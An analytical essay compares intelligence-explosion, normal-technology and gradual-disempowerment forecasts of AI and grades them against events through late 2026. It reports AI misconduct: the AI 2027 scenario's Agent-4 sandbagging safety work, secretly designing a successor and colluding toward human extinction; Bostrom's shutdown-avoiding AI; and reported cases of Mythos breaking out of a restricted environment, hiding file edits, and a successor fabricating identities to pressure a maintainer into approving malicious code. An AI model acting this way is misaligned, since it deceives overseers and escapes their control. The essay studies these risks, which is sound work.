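Well before American forces used the Maven system in Iran, writers had published broader accounts of how AI would change economies, governments and armies. Three of these are grand narratives, because each traces most of the future to one cause. People who expect an *intelligence explosion* point to AI that speeds up AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who see AI as "normal technology", emphasise how slowly people and organisations adopt new tools. Jan Kulveit and others who warn of "gradual disempowerment" start from the prospect that companies and governments will stop needing people.

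### From Good to "Situational Awareness"

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of these ideas. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described it in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

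Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the remark into a theory in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to an intellect far better than any human's in virtually every field. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as the effort going into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort is fairly steady while people do the work, but it grows with the system's ability once the system does most of the work on itself. Progress is then exponential if the difficulty stays the same, and steady if the difficulty rises in step with ability. The speed of progress therefore depends heavily on how quickly improvements get harder, which nobody in 2014 could measure.

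In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a fast enough takeoff could give the leading project a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The AI itself might end up with that advantage. He thought a system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of newer theories, lists the book among the accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

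Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates on the theory in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold each year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together these multiplied to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He argued that similar growth had turned GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, into GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student. Another such jump would bring models that could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Millions of copies of these models might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

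The trend in computing power was well documented, but the comparison with schoolchildren was a judgement, and the 2027 date depended on both. Aschenbrenner's advice to the American government came from his fear of China. He wanted the AI companies to guard their secrets far better, and expected the government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, much as it had with the atomic bomb.

### AI 2027, step by step

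*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The team started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the result and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

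OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. Coding comes first, partly because a computer can check whether a program works, which makes training easier.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Progress in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Well-defined coding tasks, under careful management | 1.5 times normal speed |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Research engineering, almost as well as the top human experts | 3 times |
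| March 2027 | Agent-3 | All coding, better and much faster than the best humans | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI research, better than any human | about 50 times |

"3 times" means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. This is because experiments still take time and computer chips, and Agent-3 is weak at choosing which ones to run, a skill that Kokotajlo and colleagues call "research taste". Progress speeds up much more once AI acquires that skill too. Even then, the rapid progress has a limit. If human researchers would have exhausted a line of research in five to ten years, AI that works 100 times as fast exhausts it in 18 to 37 days.

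In *AI 2027*, China begins with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. It starts merging its companies' research in 2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the American government takes notice at about this time, perhaps because AI might give a decisive strategic advantage in cyberwarfare. DeepCent stays about two months behind OpenBrain, so a pause would put the American lead at risk.

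Meanwhile OpenBrain's safety researchers understand their AI systems less and less. Training rewards Agent-4 for completing difficult tasks and for appearing honest, but in all but a few subjects nobody can tell whether it actually is honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain specified. Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety work, which suggests that the unaltered copies were holding back. The researchers describe this and other warning signs in a memo. A whistleblower leaks it, and in October 2027 a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

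In one ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins people's trust with excellent advice, and they let it manage the economy and the weapons programmes. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then agree to build a joint replacement, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

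In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The researchers cut the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the system down. They train replacements whose reasoning people can read. The president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which preserves the country's lead. Superintelligence arrives in 2028 and does what its owners want. Its owners are a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials. Most people become richer but have little say in what happens.

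The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about the timing. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually everything people can. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years 10 per cent has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030.

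Kokotajlo and colleagues included predicted test scores so that people could check the story. In mid-2025 AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person gets about 70. In early 2026 they would score 80 and match top experts on AI engineering tasks that take those experts eight hours. If agents missed these scores by a wide margin, that would count against the trends that the story extends.

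AI 2027 is much less confident about what comes after 2026. It estimates that AI might go from research engineer to better than everyone at everything in anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, which is five times faster or slower than in its story. A quiet 2027 would therefore disprove the story's dates but not its mechanism, which would be in doubt if AI took over most of the research and progress hardly sped up.

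The scenario's authors say they hope it does not happen, and they don't offer it as a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, contains their advice to governments. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The two countries spend the extra years working on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and on spreading the power that AI brings. Aschenbrenner, who had started from a similar forecast, wanted America to win the race.

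### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor happened to publish *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it.

Their causal chain has four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users find out what the product is good for, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Then organisations, laws and habits adapt, which might eventually lead to highly personalised software. Better models speed up the first stage but do much less for the others.

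Electric power shows how long the last stage can take. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor discussed American doctors in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A majority of doctors in one survey used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage riskier uses. Other bottlenecks are unrelated to AI. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

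Narayanan and Kapoor also separate deployment (making a tool available) from diffusion (people making real use of it). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. They therefore see no reason to change their minds when a new model impresses or to celebrate when one disappoints.

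Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be few real tasks on which AI will far surpass trained people the way it has in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring humans close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology, and that people will have AI tools too. They think much of the future is unpredictable, so extra computing power would soon stop helping.

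One can accept their economics without accepting their case on safety. An attacker who uses AI doesn't have to reorganise a company first, so slow diffusion offers no protection. They rely instead on defenders having the same tools. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automatic bug-finding programs have outperformed unaided humans for years and that anyone can download them. These programs ended up helping defenders more, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems, but for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

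The precedent is more reassuring about software, which a company can repair overnight, than about biology, where a patch cannot undo the harm to victims. To stop biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would block the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of jobs but not of risk, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers.

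Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view of AI as a normal technology. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in Asterisk in November 2025 with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, defines *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which each system builds a better one. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would also reconsider significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

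These tests are clear enough, and the two predictions about forecasting and persuasion are even better. Much of the rest is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim almost tautological. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

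Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments for *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it wherever it starts. Governments could pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and track dangerous biological materials. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting the technology itself would work badly, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Governments that tried to keep dangerous models out of circulation would have to control more and more of what people may publish.

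They concede that their plan's main weakness is that it needs patient cooperation between many agencies, which the American government is not good at. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, adds that their argument does not apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had described a different kind of catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit leads a research group at Charles University in Prague. The paper's scenario does not require a jump in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against anyone. Humanity could lose control even if every system followed its instructions.

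Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate control, through votes and consumer choices, but they think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. Workers then spend their wages, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Most of a café's customers can afford coffee because somebody needs their work.

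If AI does the work better or more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers. A firm that insists on human staff and human decisions loses business to firms that don't. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, which speeds up the replacement. The economy might still grow rapidly, but more and more of its output would go to things that AI systems need.

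States similarly depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a *rentier state*, one that lives on oil revenue and can afford to ignore its citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Oil states also still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and a state that automated those jobs would not.

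Their argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so the worst tended to disappear with the communities they ruined. AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, which would remove that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it with little prompting.

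Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct each other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they argue, this would only move the problem, because people who live on state payments lose their leverage over the state while the state gains leverage over them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also lobby against the rules meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades. People might remain comfortable while their influence shrinks, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Because this loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to human extinction.

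The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity* points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people keep a large set of jobs that AI can't do, they keep much of their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring trends such as the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether voting still changes policy. If these held steady while AI became much more capable, that would count heavily against their theory. But they do not name a result that would refute it, give no threshold or date, and list the search for tipping points as a research question. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, is more specific, giving a 40 per cent chance that between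 2030 and 2040 humanity will cede control in a way that leads to its extinction.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) recommends that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support human work. It also calls for faster and more representative democratic procedures. The paper describes most of the limits on AI as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone will fall behind those that do not. It also says nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

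### Where the stories agree

The table divides each story into the four claims.

| Claim | Intelligence explosion | Normal technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates coding and then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything | AI improves, but leaves trained people with tools far behind at few real tasks | AI comes to do nearly all work better or more cheaply, without a sudden jump |
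| Use | The leading company uses its best AI for research first, and governments later rely on it | Adoption takes decades and is slowest where errors are dangerous | Competition pushes firms and states to replace people |
| Contest | China steals and races, while AI systems outwit the people checking them | Defenders use the same tools as attackers, and institutions adapt | Those who resist lose out, and each system weakens the others |
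| Outcome | Extinction, or a small group in control of superintelligence | Large, gradual change with people in charge | A permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction |

The predictions in the first two columns for the next few years overlap more than one would expect. In Asterisk, the two teams agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but that the world of early 2029 would probably look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

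They also agreed that companies should report on the safety of their models and admit independent auditors, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that nobody should give current AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. Kulveit and colleagues did not take part, but their calls for human oversight and better measurement are consistent with these policies.

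*AI 2027* also contains a version of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over much of their power before anyone takes it by force. Even in its happier ending, nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies, much as it might come from oil in a poor country with giant oil fields, and people wonder whether to ask the AI what their society should do next. In the other ending, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who accept its help.

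The sharpest disagreement is over whether the spread of AI through the economy is good. Both teams in the joint essay think it generally is, because people benefit from AI and learn how to handle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives society time to steer. But Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary adoption, through a series of individually sensible decisions, is how people would lose any ability to steer.

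## How the AI stories compare with events up to December 2026

*AI 2027* is the easiest of the three stories to grade because it attached numbers to particular months. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded the first year itself, much as O'Hanlon had graded his own forecast of military technology. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100 per cent means that events moved as fast as in the story. Taken together, the predictions for 2025 had a pace of about 65 per cent.

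### The first year of AI 2027

One clear miss was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in existing software. The best score was 72 per cent when the story came out, and the forecast for the middle of 2025 was 85 per cent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5 per cent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
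|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start on American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project lowered its own grade by averaging by category instead. That was the right choice, because the project had been much less sure what abilities a given amount of computing power would produce. It also found one possible exception to computing power growing on schedule. As far as it could tell, no company had trained a model with substantially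 more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. This also matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast, which extended the growth of training runs.

The grade for coding agents is less certain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a *time horizon*, the length of software task (in the hours a skilled person would need) that an AI system completes at a given rate of success. Progress on this measure was either 66 or 104 per cent of the predicted pace, depending on whether an error in the graph published in 2025 is corrected. Because one correction can change the grade that much, the second digit of "65 per cent" deserves little weight.

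The descriptive predictions did better. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and programmers quickly adopted coding agents. The authors admit that some of this was already true in April 2025. They also note a possible counterexample to their prediction that chatbots would have no more incidents as extreme as Bing's "Sydney". In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts.

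The authors then used the grade to revise their dates. The story appeared in April 2025 and describes AI taking over AI research between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would take about 32 to 51 months (21 ÷ 0.65 and 33 ÷ 0.65), putting the takeover between about December 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

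This method stretches the whole timeline evenly, even though progress in the story speeds up once AI does the research. Slow gains in test scores in 2025 are decent evidence about when that speedup might start, but poor evidence about how fast progress would be afterwards.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Other forecasters also expected too much of 2025. In one survey, they predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual best was 81 per cent. Epoch AI also found, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, that forecasters had overestimated progress, but did not think they should change their views much.

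Kokotajlo's own forecast had slipped by January 2026, when his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers was late 2029, according to the *AI 2027 Update* (2026) from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. In April he moved his date about a year and a half earlier, because METR's time horizon had begun doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because coding agents had impressed him. By August it was November 2027. Between January and August, his co-author Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to January 2030, and FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031. Forecasts that change by about two years within months are far less precise than a month-by-month story suggests.

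The August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also regraded the story and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. By the same arithmetic as before, AI would begin to take over research between March and October 2027.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that by December the best AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her guess had been too low. METR's tasks had become nearly too easy by then, and the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

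In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing any of the research.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

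Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 per cent a year before that.

His first reason is that progress sped up in 2024 and he split the difference between the new trend and the old one. His second is that he misread the shape of the curve. Early in such a trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. Someone who sees 2 become 4 and expects 10 to become 12 will quickly fall behind the trend.

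The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt had predicted something like this in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

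This also counts against the joint essay in Asterisk, in which both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment, so the expectation is still defensible for biology or chemistry. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that AI would far outperform trained people on few real tasks, and research mathematics is now a strong candidate for one.

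The intelligence explosion story's claim about capabilities has partly held. AI improved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* described but faster than nearly everyone else expected. The normal-technology claim has also partly held, though mathematics is the main case that doesn't fit it. The gradual disempowerment story requires only that AI keep improving steadily, which it has.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

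None of these scores measures whether AI speeds up AI research, which an intelligence explosion would require. Early evidence suggested that it might not. A randomised METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

METR repeated the experiment, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI, and those programmers probably gain the most from it. METR (2026) concluded in February that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, but the earlier trial had shown that people judge such gains poorly.

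Access was much better from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

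That estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace (0.8 × 0.9), so AI alone would have the company moving at about 1.7 times its old speed.

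Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's reaction, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All the forecasters now think that AI better than a whole team of the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

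A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take. AI improves through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If larger training runs did not cause the acceleration, algorithms must account for all of it, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require researchers and experiments. Suppose both matter equally, so that

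progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays on its old trend, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a factor of about ten. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

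People outside Anthropic cannot check much of this, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other limits that METR disclosed. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

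Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first endorsed METR's findings, raised the most useful objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to give them more experiments to run. If Anthropic had used twice as much computing power for experiments as its trend implied, overall progress would have been about 24 per cent faster even without help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) later estimated that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration.

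Tadepalli also doubts the polls. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed.

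AI probably does speed up AI research at Anthropic noticeably, but nobody outside the company can yet say whether the speedup is 1.2 or 1.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. Even the higher figure would not show that AI will soon surpass people at everything. Tadepalli points out that this step may depend on data from fields outside AI research, about which METR collected no evidence.

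### Money, work and reliability

Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, because it is the hardest to game (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*). In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Aschenbrenner expected a single company to reach $100 billion by the middle of the year, which was too optimistic by less than a factor of two.

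Much of the growth comes from programming. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from more than $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026. Both *AI 2027* and the normal-technology story can explain why programming came first, since a computer can check code and mistakes in it usually do little harm.

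Adoption is less impressive outside programming. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is more than the 4 per cent most forecasters expected but still a small share. Revenue can be high while use is low if a small group of customers spends heavily.

Reliability probably explains some of the gap. In February, Opus 4.6 completed tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but only about half the time. The best time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate did not reach three hours until April, so requiring fewer failures cuts the length of a usable task to a quarter or less. The 80 per cent rate is the stricter of METR's two usual standards, but it still allows one failure in five, which would be unacceptable in a pharmacy.

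*AI 2027* looks most premature on reliability. In one version of the *AI 2027* model, set to match the scenario's speed, the 80 per cent horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast about six hours and thought in October that this was on track. A twentyfold shortfall seems odd when the research speed-up is five months ahead of schedule. Part of the explanation may be that METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well, and part may be that AI can help researchers a great deal while they still check its work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

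Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models produced the ratings used for this estimate, which is a reason for caution. Still, the intelligence explosion story's prediction that leading companies would use their best AI for research first has held. The claim that adoption is slow has held for most of the economy but not for software.

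### Rivals, governments and attackers

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on one company having a clear lead, which the fictional president tries to protect. In reality, the leading American companies were within two months of each other at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind seemed to have dropped out of the race in 2026, then caught up in the autumn with its Gemini 4 models. Tadepalli reads this as evidence against the whole mechanism, since a company with better internal AI for research should have pulled away. There may still be a gap between the companies' unreleased models, but no company looks close to a decisive strategic advantage.

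China has played little visible part in events so far, and in April FutureSearch saw this as a reason to expect a smaller role for it later. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027. That date is still to come, and a successful theft might not become public. Aschenbrenner expected freely downloadable models to fall behind as companies guarded their secrets, but the best of them, which are Chinese, are still only months behind the leaders.

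The story was less accurate about governments. In it, the Pentagon draws steadily closer to the leading company. Anthropic did sign a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but in February 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He did so after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked the designation, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October.

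FutureSearch sees a parallel between the government's blacklisting of an entire company in 2026 and a passage in *AI 2027* in which officials push out people who sympathise with AI safety. The parallel is loose, because the passage is set in 2027 and describes individuals losing their jobs. A long scenario contains hundreds of details, so some are bound to resemble the news. FutureSearch acknowledges this problem and does not try to count how many details were right.

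The story's predictions about hacking fit events more closely. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to write code. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems first.

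This case is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They had argued that defenders would benefit from the same tools as attackers, and here defenders got the tools first. But that happened because a company withheld a dangerous model from general release, a sort of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor think works badly over time. The head of Anthropic's team estimated that competitors might build something similar within six to 18 months.

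Early signs have also appeared of the trouble that *AI 2027* expects between AI systems and the people who check them. When researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, it combined four flaws to reach the internet and emailed one of them. In another test, it hid its changes to files it should not have been able to edit. Anthropic later said, as Bot Mutiny reported, that a successor, Claude Mythos 5, had invented fake identities during a British government test to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. These cases show systems breaking rules to finish a task, which is less serious than Agent-4's long deception in pursuit of its own goals.

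Opposition came earlier than in the story, where the vote on slowing down takes place in October 2027. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside a debate already under way. The AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It argues that companies do not know how to align a superhuman researcher, and that a misaligned one would design its own successors.

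Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about hacking and governments' growing interest in AI, but so far wrong about the size of the leader's advantage. Defenders have kept up, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, helped by a head start that may not last.

### Effects on the economy

AI has not yet had a large measurable effect on GDP or employment. This is one of the few things most forecasters predicted correctly, including Todd, who wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

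SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes AI's effects on jobs so far as uneven. Human resources executives say companies are merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI can do many of the tasks, which would not show up as layoffs. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, and there is some evidence that AI has reduced demand for young white-collar workers. Other causes could produce similar figures, since employers worried about the economy also stop hiring before they lay people off.

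AI's effects have been small so far, which fits the normal-technology story's claim about outcomes. This support is weaker than it appears, because *AI 2027* also describes ordinary life continuing through most of 2026. The two stories' economic forecasts differ greatly only after the point at which AI either takes over research or fails to.

### Claims that nobody can grade yet

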